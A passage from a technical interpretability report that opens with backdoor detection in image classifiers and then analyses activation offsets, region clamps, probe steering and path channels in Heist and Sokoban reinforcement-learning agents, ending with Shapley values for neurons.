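Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without. In most groups of networks with backdoors, the patterns it found changed the classification of at least 90% of the test pictures. The lowest figure was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector, compared with 5% for the same kind of network without a backdoor. Some clean networks also scored high, up to 80% on CIFAR-10, where some of the patterns looked like antlers and caused pictures to be classified as deer. Nobody had planted this link, but the networks had learned it so strongly that it worked much like a backdoor. To decide whether a score is unusually high, ABS compares it with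 the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same network.

*DeBUGCN*, a later detection method, notes that ABS gives promising results but needs a lot of computation on large networks. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers without looking inside the network, and did better than ABS in most of its tests. Those tests included kinds of trigger that its search was designed to cover, so the comparison may favour it. Sweeping activations may therefore not be the best way to detect a backdoor, but it shows which neurons are involved.

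ABS also assumes that changing one neuron is enough to raise the score of the attacker's class. If a backdoor depends on two neurons together, sweeping each one separately may show nothing. Sweeping pairs is possible but takes much more computation. In the earlier example of 32 channels and 21 values, there are 496 pairs of channels with 441 combinations of values each, so testing them all in 50 mazes would take about 10.9 million rollouts instead of 33,600.

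## Shifting a whole layer and clamping a region

Most of the values that redirected the Heist agent when set at a single position were far outside the channel's natural range. The student who trained the agent got clearer results from two broader edits. One adds the same constant to every activation in a layer, and the other sets the activations over part of the maze to zero.

### What a constant does to the next layer

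An offset sounds neutral, because it raises every activation equally and keeps all the differences between them. Its effect on the next layer is not neutral, though. If every activation X rises by a constant d, the convolution formula for channel c of that layer becomes

b[c] + Σ W[c, k, p, q] · (X[k, i + p, j + q] + d) = A[c, i, j] + d · S[c]

where A[c, i, j] is the value without the offset and S[c] is the sum of all the weights in the channel's filter. The offset therefore has the same effect as changing the bias of every channel in the next layer, by an amount that differs from channel to channel.

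Suppose three channels have weights that sum to 2, 0 and −1.5. An offset of 0.5 raises the first by 1, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.75. The weights of the vertical-edge filter from the start of this report sum to 0, so a uniform offset doesn't change its output: both sides of the edge rise by the same amount. In a filter with 288 weights of random sign and a typical size of 0.05, the sum is usually around 0.05 · √288 = 0.85 in size. An offset of 4.8 would move a typical channel by about 4, and about half the channels would go down.

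The shift is also uneven at the borders. Many networks surround each grid with zeros so that the filter can extend past the border, and the offset doesn't change those zeros. At the left border, the edge filter's −1 weights fall on the zeros and its +1 weights fall on raised activations, so its output rises by 3d; at the right border, it falls by 3d. In an 8-by-8 grid, 28 of the 64 positions touch a border. None of this applies when the offset is added to conv4a, the Heist agent's last convolutional layer, because conv4a feeds a fully connected layer, where each unit shifts by d times the sum of its own weights.

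If a ReLU sits between the offset and the next layer, an offset of d changes the next layer's input by ReLU(a + d) − ReLU(a), where a is the normal activation. With an offset of 4.8, the change is 4.8 where a is 2, 1.8 where a is −3, and 0 where a is −12.6. A positive offset therefore makes activations just below zero positive but has no effect on those far below it. With an offset of −5.8, every activation below 5.8 becomes zero after the ReLU, so positive and negative offsets don't simply have opposite effects.

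Poupart and colleagues added their offsets after the ReLU, where the formula for S[c] holds exactly, and fitted a separate offset for each unit. The Heist offset is much coarser because it uses one number for the whole layer.

### The offset sweep

The student ran the sweep in the cross-shaped maze without locks, which has one object in each arm. In each run, the student added the same constant to every activation in every channel of one layer and recorded which object the agent collected. These are the most striking results:

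| Layer | Offset | Object | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Not given | Gem | 50% |

This experiment is better than the single-position sweep because the student shuffled the objects between the arms from run to run. An edit that only pushed the agent in one direction would lead it to each object about 25% of the time. The agent reached the green key in 94% of runs, so it must have been finding the key wherever it was. The offset contains no information about location, so that information must come from the layer's own activations, which the offset leaves in place.

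The agent more often ended runs with nothing towards the extremes of the sweep, although the student describes overall collection as still fairly high. The shares in the table imply that at most 6% of runs ended this way at +4.8 in conv4a, so the agent was still navigating well. At −5.8, the agent collected the red key in 52% of runs. The other 48% includes both runs that ended with another object and runs that ended with nothing, so the table can't show whether the agent still navigated well. However, 52% is about twice the share expected from an agent choosing arms at random.

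The gem result in conv2a is much weaker than it looks. An agent that always chose an arm at random would reach the gem 25% of the time, so one that chose at random in half its runs and never chose the gem in the others would reach it 12.5% of the time. The rise to 12.2% could therefore come from confusion rather than attraction to the gem. The 50% in conv1a is well above what random choice would produce.

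Small offsets in conv2a had effects as large as those of much bigger offsets in conv4a, but we can't compare the offsets directly without knowing how much each layer's activations normally vary. If activations in conv2a usually differ from their mean by 0.2, an offset of 0.3 is large. Dividing each offset by its layer's usual spread would put them on the same scale.

The student also tried many other ways to steer the agent, including adding activation vectors towards or away from an object as Mini and colleagues had done, and found them far less effective than the offset. But the sweep has no random control. A suitable one would make an edit of the same overall size by adding 4.8 to a random half of the channels and subtracting it from the rest, at every position. If this sent the agent to the green key as often, raising all the activations together would have no special importance, and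 the offset would be one of many bias changes that happen to send the agent there.

### Where the target can be read off

The best layer for reaching the gem was the earliest one. The student thinks an edit there takes effect before the network has identified the next target, and so bypasses the usual order of targets. Linear probes seem to support this. They identified the current target with only 20.0% accuracy from conv1a, but with 96.6%, 99.3% and 97.6% accuracy from conv2a, conv3a and conv4a. That accuracy fell in the fully connected layers, while accuracy at predicting the agent's direction peaked at 67.3% in the second of them. The student concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into moves.

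The figure for conv1a is odd, however. Five single channels in that layer detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five did so for red keys and three for the gem. A linear probe on the whole layer can use these channels and ignore the rest, so it should do much better than 20% at telling which target is next. The probe may have failed to train. The probe on the last layer may also have failed, because its accuracy for direction was only 21.1%, even though the network's final outputs have to determine its moves.

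An offset in conv1a might instead change which objects the agent can detect. It shifts the bias of every channel in conv2a, which could keep information about the keys, but not the gem, from reaching later layers. Placing a single key in the maze and applying the same offset would test this. The agent should still collect the key if the offset only changed its order of preference, but wander if it can no longer detect the key.

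### Zeroing three arms

The student's other edit used the same kind of maze. In one example, the agent normally went to the blue key. When the student clamped the activations to zero in the regions covering the left, bottom and right arms, the agent went to the green key in the remaining arm. The picture and the walls didn't change, so the agent could still have entered any arm. It went to the unclamped arm in 100% of trials.

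The student then shuffled the objects. The agent still avoided the clamped regions, whichever object was there, which the student calls repulsion. Without an edit, a randomly picked arm would contain the agent's chosen object about 25% of the time, so the change to 100% is large.

This result is more convincing than the single-position clamps because zero is a value these activations normally take. In the channels the student describes, activations move close to zero around an object once the agent has collected it. Zeroing a region therefore gives the later layers roughly the input they would receive if the agent had already collected the objects there.

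Zero can still be a poor choice for some channels. It was well outside the natural range of channel 7 in the maze agent's last convolutional layer, and the same could be true of a Heist channel that is strongly active everywhere. A patch of exact zeros in many channels at once may also be rare in normal play. A safer method would be to remove the object from one arm in a copy of the maze, run the network on that copy and insert the activations from the empty arm. Every inserted value would then be one the network produces for an empty arm.

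The clamp's effect can also be explained simply, since zeroing all the channels over an arm removes nearly everything the layer has computed about it, including whether it contains a key. With three arms hidden, the agent has only one object left to approach. We would expect this of almost any agent whose later layers find objects from their positions in the grid. Similarly, zeroing tree channels in part of a generated picture removed the trees there. The experiment shows that the layer is organised by place and that the agent depends on it, but not which activations in the region matter or what they represent.

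### Backward elimination

To find out which channels were responsible, the student used backward elimination, which starts with all the channels and discards those that turn out to be unnecessary. The usual procedure is:

1. Clamp the region in all 32 channels and check that the agent avoids it in every trial.
2. Leave one channel unclamped and measure how often the agent still avoids the region. Do this for each channel in turn.
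3. Permanently drop the channel that made the least difference.
4. Repeat with the channels that remain, and stop when dropping any of them makes the clamp less reliable.

The student ended up with 13 of the 32 channels. Clamping only these made the agent avoid the region in 100% of trials, wherever the objects were. Dropping one more channel lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

Going from 32 channels to 13 in this way takes 437 tests, plus 13 to confirm that no further channel can be removed. Testing every possible set would take more than four billion. However, backward elimination may not find the smallest set that works, and other sets may work too. Suppose that 20 channels each add 1 to an arm's attraction, and the agent ignores any arm with a total below 8. Clamping any 13 of the 20 lowers the total to 7, which is enough, but clamping 12 leaves it at 8. Backward elimination would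 then stop at one of 77,520 equally good sets of 13 channels, and which one it found would depend only on the order of the tests.

Running the elimination several times, with ties broken at random, would show whether the same channels remain each time. Random sets of 13 channels would serve as a control. If many of these sets also worked every time, the chosen channels would have no special role.

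A small sample can also give a 100% success rate by chance. A set that fails 5% of the time would pass 20 trials in a row with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Testing the final set on new mazes would give a fairer estimate of how often it works.

The largest drop, 25%, might come from a channel that is essential for only one of the four arms. Leaving that channel unclamped would make the clamp fail in that arm alone, which is a quarter of the cases. Reporting the results for each arm separately would show whether this happened.

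The 13 channels fit Mini and colleagues' description of the maze agent's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Zeroing a single channel in the Heist agent would probably have shown very little.

### Negative activations as a map of what is left

The student's explanation of these results came from watching channels over complete levels. In the six channels that varied most, the mean activation jumped upwards each time the agent collected something. Maps of single channels showed that strongly negative activations followed the layout of the maze at the start, and that the mean jumped because the activations around each object moved close to zero when the agent collected it. In channel 18 of conv4a, the mean rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end.

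The student proposes from this that the network uses spatial gating, in which negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit and disappear as it collects the objects. Zeroing a region would then erase its mark, so the agent would stop treating it as a place to visit. Adding a positive offset would make the whole layer look as it does later in the level, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

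The rises may have a simpler cause, because the image changes whenever the agent picks up a key. The key disappears from the maze and, according to the rules for Heist in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), appears in the top right corner of the screen with any others the agent holds. A channel that responds negatively to visible keys would show the same rises without tracking what remains to be done.

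Editing the picture could distinguish the two possibilities. An experimenter could leave the blue key drawn in the maze after the agent has collected it, while still showing it in the corner. If the activations around the key cleared anyway, the network would be using the corner to identify finished places. If they stayed negative, they would reflect the visible key. The student's account could still be partly right in that case, since a visible key is normally one the agent hasn't collected, but "places with a key" would be a more accurate description than "places still to visit".

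### Marking or suppressing

The student gives two inconsistent accounts of the negative activations. In one, they mark regions of interest. In the other, they suppress the representations of future objectives, and the suppression lifts as the agent completes each objective.

Two observations favour the view that negative values mark a region rather than suppress it. First, setting them to zero made the agent less likely to go there, whereas lifting suppression should have made it more likely. Second, when the agent collects the blue key and the green key becomes the next target, suppression should lift around the green key, but the student saw clearing around the object that the agent had just collected.

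But negative values may not have either effect. A ReLU can't output −12.6, so the student must have recorded these activations before a ReLU. If this network has a ReLU directly after conv4a, a negative activation and a clamped one both reach the next layer as 0, so erasing a negative mark would have no effect.

The clamp did have an effect, so in that case it must have worked by removing positive activations from the same regions. Channel 18 would pass nothing on in its negative areas, and the information that attracts the agent would lie in other channels or in scattered positive values. Clamping a region to zero would still make the agent avoid it, but the explanation would get the sign of the relevant activations wrong.

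An experimenter could test the marking account by clamping the region in two separate sets of runs, zeroing only the negative activations in one and only the positive activations in the other. If the marking account is right, removing the negative values should be enough to keep the agent away. Another check is attribution, which *Understanding RL Vision* used to estimate how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to the network's prediction of success. Negative regions with an attribution of zero would be unlikely to guide the agent.

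### Explaining the offset results

The size of the best positive offset, 4.8, at first seems to fit the account fairly well. The mean of channel 18 rises by 11.8 over a level, so if the three keys contribute equally, each pickup raises it by about 3.9. The offset is slightly larger than the rise from one pickup, after which the green key is next.

By the same arithmetic, an offset of about 8 should send the agent to the red key, and one of about 12 to the gem. However, the red key's highest share in conv4a came at a negative offset, and the gem's share never exceeded 3%. Most other channels also vary less than channel 18, so an offset that matches the effect of one pickup on channel 18 shifts them too far.

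An offset also can't reproduce how the marks clear, because it shifts every activation equally. When the agent collects the blue key, the activations near that key go to about zero while those around the other objects stay negative. Suppose the activations in the four arms start at −16, −12, −12 and −12, with the blue key in the first arm. Collecting the key changes them to 0, −12, −12 and −12, while an offset of 4.8 changes them to −11.2, −7.2, −7.2 and −7.2. The blue key's arm still has the strongest mark after the offset. If the agent goes to the green key anyway, it must be responding to the overall level of the layer rather than to the local marks that the region clamp is supposed to erase.

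Giving each channel its own shift would more closely imitate the effect of collecting the blue key. The experimenter could record each channel's mean activation before and after the agent collects the key, then add the differences to a run where the key is still present. If later layers use the overall activation to determine which stage of the level the agent has reached, this edit should send the agent to the green key at least as reliably as the uniform offset, while disturbing the other channels less.

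Negative offsets favoured the red key, which is harder to explain because they should make the layer look like an even earlier stage, when the blue key is the obvious target. The student is unsure why this happens and suggests some kind of wraparound, in which very low values produce unexpected targets.

A ReLU after conv4a would provide a more definite explanation. With an offset of −5.8, it would let through only activations above 5.8, each reduced by 5.8. If the red key causes the highest activations in some channels, its signal would remain after those from the other objects had been set to zero. Recording the highest activation at each object would test this. The ReLU would also explain why the agent more often collects nothing at the negative end, because a large enough negative offset sets the whole layer to zero and the agent then chooses moves without any information about the maze.

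The student also suggests that the red key was harder to reach than the green one because the agent always collects it last of the three, and so has learned most strongly not to go there first. *EnvGen* (2024) describes the locks as opening only in order, so going to the red key first gains nothing in a full level. But the result depends on the layer. In conv2a, an offset of just 0.30 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs, so the habit can't hinder every edit equally.

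The student accepts that an offset puts the network in states it doesn't normally reach, and may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one that normally selects the target. That caution seems right, because the account predicts the effects of negative offsets poorly. The sweep is good evidence that a change with no spatial information can alter which object the agent chooses, but much weaker evidence for how the agent chooses in ordinary play.

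### Other agents

All these results come from one game and one reduced network, and most come from a single snapshot. The student found the pattern of clearing negative regions in other snapshots too, but channel 18 and the exact list of 13 channels describe the agent at one moment in training. The snapshots all come from the same training run, so an agent with different starting weights might not develop the same pattern. The full IMPALA network, whose skip connections carry negative values past a ReLU, might also solve the game differently.

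The Craftax transformer also has several possible targets, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* had little success steering it with probe directions. The offset is the edit that worked in Heist, so it would be natural to try it on the Craftax agent too.

Adding the same offset to every activation might fail in a transformer for a reason unrelated to how it represents goals. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of all the activations at a position before each block. If the activations are 1, 3 and 8, the average is 4 and the block receives −3, −1 and 4, up to a change of scale. Adding 5 to all three raises the average to 9, so the block receives the same values and the offset has no effect.

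## Editing the channels that hold a plan in a Sokoban agent

Researchers studying an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, labelled most of the network's channels, predicted from the labels what each edit should do, and then made the edits. The student who studied the Heist agent edited its channels first and then tried to work out what they represented.

### Sokoban and the recurrent network

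In Sokoban, the player has to push every box in a walled room onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless move can make the level unsolvable. Each level here measures 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer wall, and has four boxes and four targets.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed DRC(3,3), a network based on a 2019 design called Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. It has three layers of 32 channels and runs all three layers three times before each move. Every channel has one position for each square of the board. After two billion steps of reinforcement learning, the network solved 99.3% of the easiest set of new levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

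Unlike the maze agent, this network has a memory. Each layer keeps two blocks of numbers from one run to the next, a cell state c and a hidden state h, and updates them by

c = f · c_previous + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

The blocks i, j, f and o come from convolutions over the picture and hidden states. Every activation in h lies between −1 and 1 because o and tanh(c) both do. An edit to h can affect later moves both through the memory and by changing where the agent ends up.

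The hidden state h holds most of the network's memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its mean at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by about 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level, so they focused on the 96 channels of h.

Researchers already suspected that the network plans ahead, because its solve rate on medium levels rises from 76.6% to 81.3% when it processes the first picture for six extra steps before moving.

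### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labelled them by hand.

| Group | What the activations mark | Channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
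| Pooled next action | The next move, at every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 |

The path channels are the 59 box-movement, agent-movement and combined-path channels. A high activation at a square means a box or the agent will move from there in the channel's direction. For example, if a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a box-down channel is active at the two squares the box leaves by moving down, and a box-right channel is active at the two it leaves by moving right.

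Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. This lets the network plan two pushes through the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and then the activation passes to a short-term channel.

Anyone who edits these channels has to check each one's alignment and sign. Many are offset from the board by about a square, and some mark their direction with strongly negative values. Raising the activation in one of these negative channels would erase a planned move instead of adding one.

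### Wiping a channel's memory

If path channels store the plan, the network should do badly without their memory. Ordinary zero ablation is a poor test of this, because it also removes what a channel computes from the current picture. Taufeeque and colleagues used a narrower edit, which they call single-step cache ablation:

1. Take the network's memory from before the previous move and set the chosen channels to zero in it.
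2. Run the network on the previous picture. The chosen channels fill up again, using that picture and the intact channels.
3. Use these recomputed values as the channels' memory when the network processes the current picture and chooses a move.

The network computes the inserted values, so they should be closer to the channel's natural activations than a constant zero. They contain whatever the network can compute in one step, but nothing the channel had built up over earlier moves.

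On medium levels, wiping the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, Taufeeque and colleagues also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. Group size therefore explains only part of the difference. The network without path memory still solved about 19% of the levels if these figures are percentage points, or about 32% if they are relative to the original rate.

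The test identifies channels that store information between moves, but the network can also need channels that don't. The 37 others include the eight next-action channels, which the network recomputes for each move. Wiping their memory therefore has little effect, even though they control the agent's next move almost completely, as the steering results below show.

The test also wipes the path channels as one group. Half of them are combined-path channels, whose labels are vaguer than those of the box-movement channels. Wiping the 20 box-movement channels and the 29 combined-path channels separately would show whether the plan depends mainly on the channels with the clearest meaning.

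### Steering with probes

Researchers read the plan with linear probes before anyone had labelled single channels in this kind of network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on another DRC(3,3) agent. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible output for both. Each probe used only the 32 cell-state activations at that square.

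A probe has a list of weights w for each possible answer and scores that answer by w · g, where g is the list of activations at the square. To steer the agent, Bush and colleagues added the weights to the activations:

g′ = g + w

This raises the score by w · w, the sum of the squared weights, whatever the activations were before.

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The unedited agent took the short route. They added the "never" weights along that route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

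| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better than the random weights, but the random results for the agent's route varied widely between the five sets of weights. The standard deviations were 33 to 38 points, so at least one set in each layer must have redirected the agent in more than half the levels. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance along the short route are enough to make the agent avoid it, much as zeroing three arms of the Heist maze sent that agent down the fourth. A control with a single set of random weights could easily have been misleading.

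Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, put similar probes to a harder test. They used hard standard levels, intervened at ordinary points in the game and edited only the current square of the box or agent. They also adapted the size of the edit to the activations already there:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

Here p is the probe's weight vector and α is the score the edit should reach. If p · p is 25, the current score is 5 and α is 30, the edit adds p once. If the score is already 20, it adds 0.4p, and above 30 it adds nothing. The edit also sets the scores of the competing answers to zero. In a sweep over α, low values had too little effect and high values made the agent move at random.

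The box probe predicted well, with an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds). Editing with it changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The agent probe had an F1 score of 72.3, but editing with it worked only 7.1% of the time.

That 7.1% is far below the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved with an agent probe, but the conditions differed. Their levels offered an alternative route, and they edited several squares where the agent was walking without pushing anything. On standard levels, the agent often has to push a box, and the box's planned path then determines where the agent goes. Changing one square also leaves the old plan in place on all the others, which is how Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) explain some of their failures.

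### Steering with path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues could then change the labelled channels directly instead of using the probe. They did this on 10,000 transitions (single moves taken from play) and measured how often the agent took an alternative action.

| What the edit changes | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
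| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations along the box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations along the agent probe | 20.7% |

The top two scores are the least surprising. The final layers get the next move from the pooled channels, which get it from the grid channels, so changing either set is close to changing the network's output. These scores confirm the labels but reveal little about planning. The box-movement result is more informative because those channels represent where boxes will go, and other channels have to convert that into a move by the agent.

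The two probe scores, 82.5% and 20.7%, are higher than the 49.3% and 7.1% given above because they use a more generous measure. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have trapped a box, so the 2024 study also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time (1 − 0.507³), and three with a 7.1% chance each would do so 20% of the time. The actual scores are close to these figures, so the extra attempts alone could account for most of the increase.

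The path-channel scores also count any alternative action, so the 86.3% success rate overstates how often the agent would follow a direction the experimenter picked. By the same rough calculation, that would happen about 48% of the time.

For boxes, the channels beat the probe by only 3.8 points. The 2024 study measured its probes on hard levels, while the later work mostly uses medium ones, so the difference in levels may explain even that gap. The agent-movement channels' lead of 32.5 points is too large for this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels still score low because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations. A score for randomly chosen channels would make these results easier to interpret.

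### Why a probe can predict well and steer badly

Training optimises a probe only for prediction, so the probe may rely partly on activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. In the earlier toy network, a probe that weighted both dog channels equally would detect every dog, but steering with it would apply half of the change to the channel that has no effect on the score.

The best weights for reading a signal can also differ from how the channels change when the signal changes. Suppose that channel A contains the planned move s plus background variation b, and channel B contains only b. Subtracting B from A recovers s exactly, so the ideal probe has weights +1 and −1. A real change of plan would alter only A. Adding the probe's weights to the channels raises A but also lowers B, so any later layer that uses B will receive a false background value.

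The difference between average activations with and without the planned move doesn't have this problem, because b averages out. In the example, it changes only A. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two approaches in three language models. They constructed a series of directions running from the best linear separator to the difference of means, and compared their steering effects at an equal level of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that predicted best. They changed whole layers of language models, so the result supports the general argument but doesn't show how much it matters in a Sokoban network.

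A single labelled channel can also predict behavior well without being useful for steering it. The agent-movement channels predict the agent's moves even during a push, but editing them then has little effect.

Finding information in a network also seems to be easier than finding an edit that uses it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The agents had no internet access and weren't given the results of Bush and colleagues. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 75.8% of the 11 findings, and did better at probing than at causal interventions. When Du and Chung removed two features that kept the agents working on one line of research, the recovery rate fell to 57.9%, and it fell especially far for the intervention findings. The original results had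 been public since 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, but that wouldn't explain why interventions were harder.

### Testing how the plan forms

Bush and colleagues noticed that plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The AI teams missed this, but Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that would produce it. In a box-right channel, for example, one set of filters passes activation from each square to its right-hand neighbour, extending a path away from the box. Another set passes activation to the left, extending a path back from the target. Weaker filters connect channels for different directions and let the path turn.

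On this account, a long path will fade if each square passes on less activation than it receives. The network does fail on simple zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15. If each square passed on 85% of its activation, for example, only 9% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the filter weights by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, and the activation would no longer fade. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network could solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. On a different level, which was 40 by 40, a factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic and left the plan stuck in a loop.

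The same filters can undo part of a path. When a growing path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value there, and the filters pass that value back along the path, weakening it so that an alternative can replace it. In one 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative values near a wall with positive ones of the same size. The network then kept the path and planned to push the box through the wall.

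They repeated the edit on transitions from 512 levels where a planned move had lost more than half its activation in one step after the value at a neighbouring square became negative. When they made the negative value positive, the planned move kept its activation in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing competing moves.

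Flipping the sign turns −0.8 into +0.8, which removes the signal to retreat but also adds a signal to continue. Some planned moves may have survived only because of the added signal. Setting the value to zero would remove the negative signal without adding a positive one, so it would better test whether the negative value caused the retreat.

When paths compete, the network has to select one. The weights between short-term channels for different directions are mostly negative, so each direction suppresses the others at the same square. Suppose box-down starts at 0.6 and box-right at 0.5. At each step, a channel's new value is 1.5 times its own value minus the other's, with negative results set to zero. The values become 0.4 and 0.15, then 0.45 and 0, so a small initial lead eliminates the other path.

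To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. In the unedited network, only the slightly stronger route was still active after two steps. When they zeroed the filters connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active. This edit changes weights instead of activations, so it tests the connection between the channels while letting each channel's activity develop. The demonstration is clear, but it covers only one level.

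They also wrote unfinished plans into the network's starting memory. One path would be 13 squares long when complete and the other 7, and each was two squares short of the target. Both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation, and the network chose it. When the longer path started three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to prefer short paths only because they usually reach the target first.

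### How far to trust the labels

People chose the labels by looking at the channels, so Taufeeque and colleagues also checked them by using linear regression to predict each channel's activations from features of the current board and from future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels and 48.0% for combined-path channels. A correlation of 66.4% means that the features account for about 44% of the variation (0.664²), while a correlation of 48.0% means they account for about 23%.

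The features are yes-or-no values, so they can't represent a plan that builds up gradually or a candidate plan that the network later discards. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore treat the correlations as lower bounds. The current board alone gives only 20.8% for box-movement channels, so these channels clearly contain information about future moves. The combined-path labels are less convincing, because the 21 channels without a label reach 40.2% on the same test.

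The main evidence that the findings aren't peculiar to one network comes from four more networks trained from different random starts. An automatic method labelled a channel as a path channel if the channel predicted a future move in one direction almost perfectly. It found 28 to 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each new network, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had filters that extend paths in both directions, and most had the mutual suppression between directions.

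The exact boundaries between groups are less stable. Hand labeling gives 20 box-movement and 10 agent-movement channels in the original network, while the comparison between networks gives 31 and 7 for that same network. The replication covers the channels and weights but not the edits, so the ablation and steering scores still come from one network.

Even in that network, some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

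## Whether a single channel is the right thing to test

In the Sokoban network, many single channels had readable labels, but most of the successful edits changed several channels together. The region clamp in Heist also worked with a set of 13 channels. Testing channels one at a time can mislead. Several channels may carry the same information (redundancy), so zeroing any one of them may change nothing. A feature may also span several channels, or one channel may serve several features (mixing), so that zeroing a channel has an effect that doesn't match any one feature.

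### Sharing credit between channels

In the earlier toy network, the score is the larger of two channels, both equal to 4. A second network could use the smaller one instead.

| Channels left intact | Score if the larger counts | Score if the smaller counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Only one | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the channels one at a time gives losses of 0 and 0 in the first network and 4 and 4 in the second. The losses add up to 0 or 8, although both networks have a score of 4 to explain. Shapley values always add up to the right total. For channel i out of n channels, the value is

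φ_i = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S runs over every set of the other channels, V(S) is the score with only the channels in S intact, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With two channels, S is either empty or contains the other channel. Each channel in the first network has a value of 2, as before. In the second network, the value is ½[(0 − 0) + (4 − 0)], which is also 2.

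The values are the same in both networks, so they don't show whether one channel is enough or the network needs both. An experimenter still has to zero each channel alone and then both together to find out.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, calculated these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They describe zeroing filters, but they replace each filter's output with its mean. Testing every set of filters was infeasible, so they repeatedly removed filters in random order and averaged the loss each one caused. They stopped each run once the network had practically failed, and concentrated on filters that might belong in the top 100. Each of these two shortcuts made the calculation roughly ten times faster on a smaller network.

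| Filters removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest values | Chance |
| 20 at random | Unchanged |

Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, where they respond to simple properties such as brightness and stripes. All later layers depend on these early ones, so the collapse shows that the network needs them but reveals little about how it recognises objects.

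Results for single classes are more informative. Ghorbani and Zou left out the filters that mattered most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their Shapley value for one class. Removing the top 10 for "carousel" lowered accuracy on that class to 20%, compared with 64% when a gradient-based method chose the filters. Across four classes, choosing filters by Shapley value also lowered accuracy more than choosing them by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone.

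Some filters had negative values, meaning the network did better without them. In a network that classifies faces by gender, removing the most harmful filters raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and only slightly reduced performance on the original data. Ghorbani and Zou chose the filters by accuracy on the same collection of faces, so the gain on new faces may be smaller.

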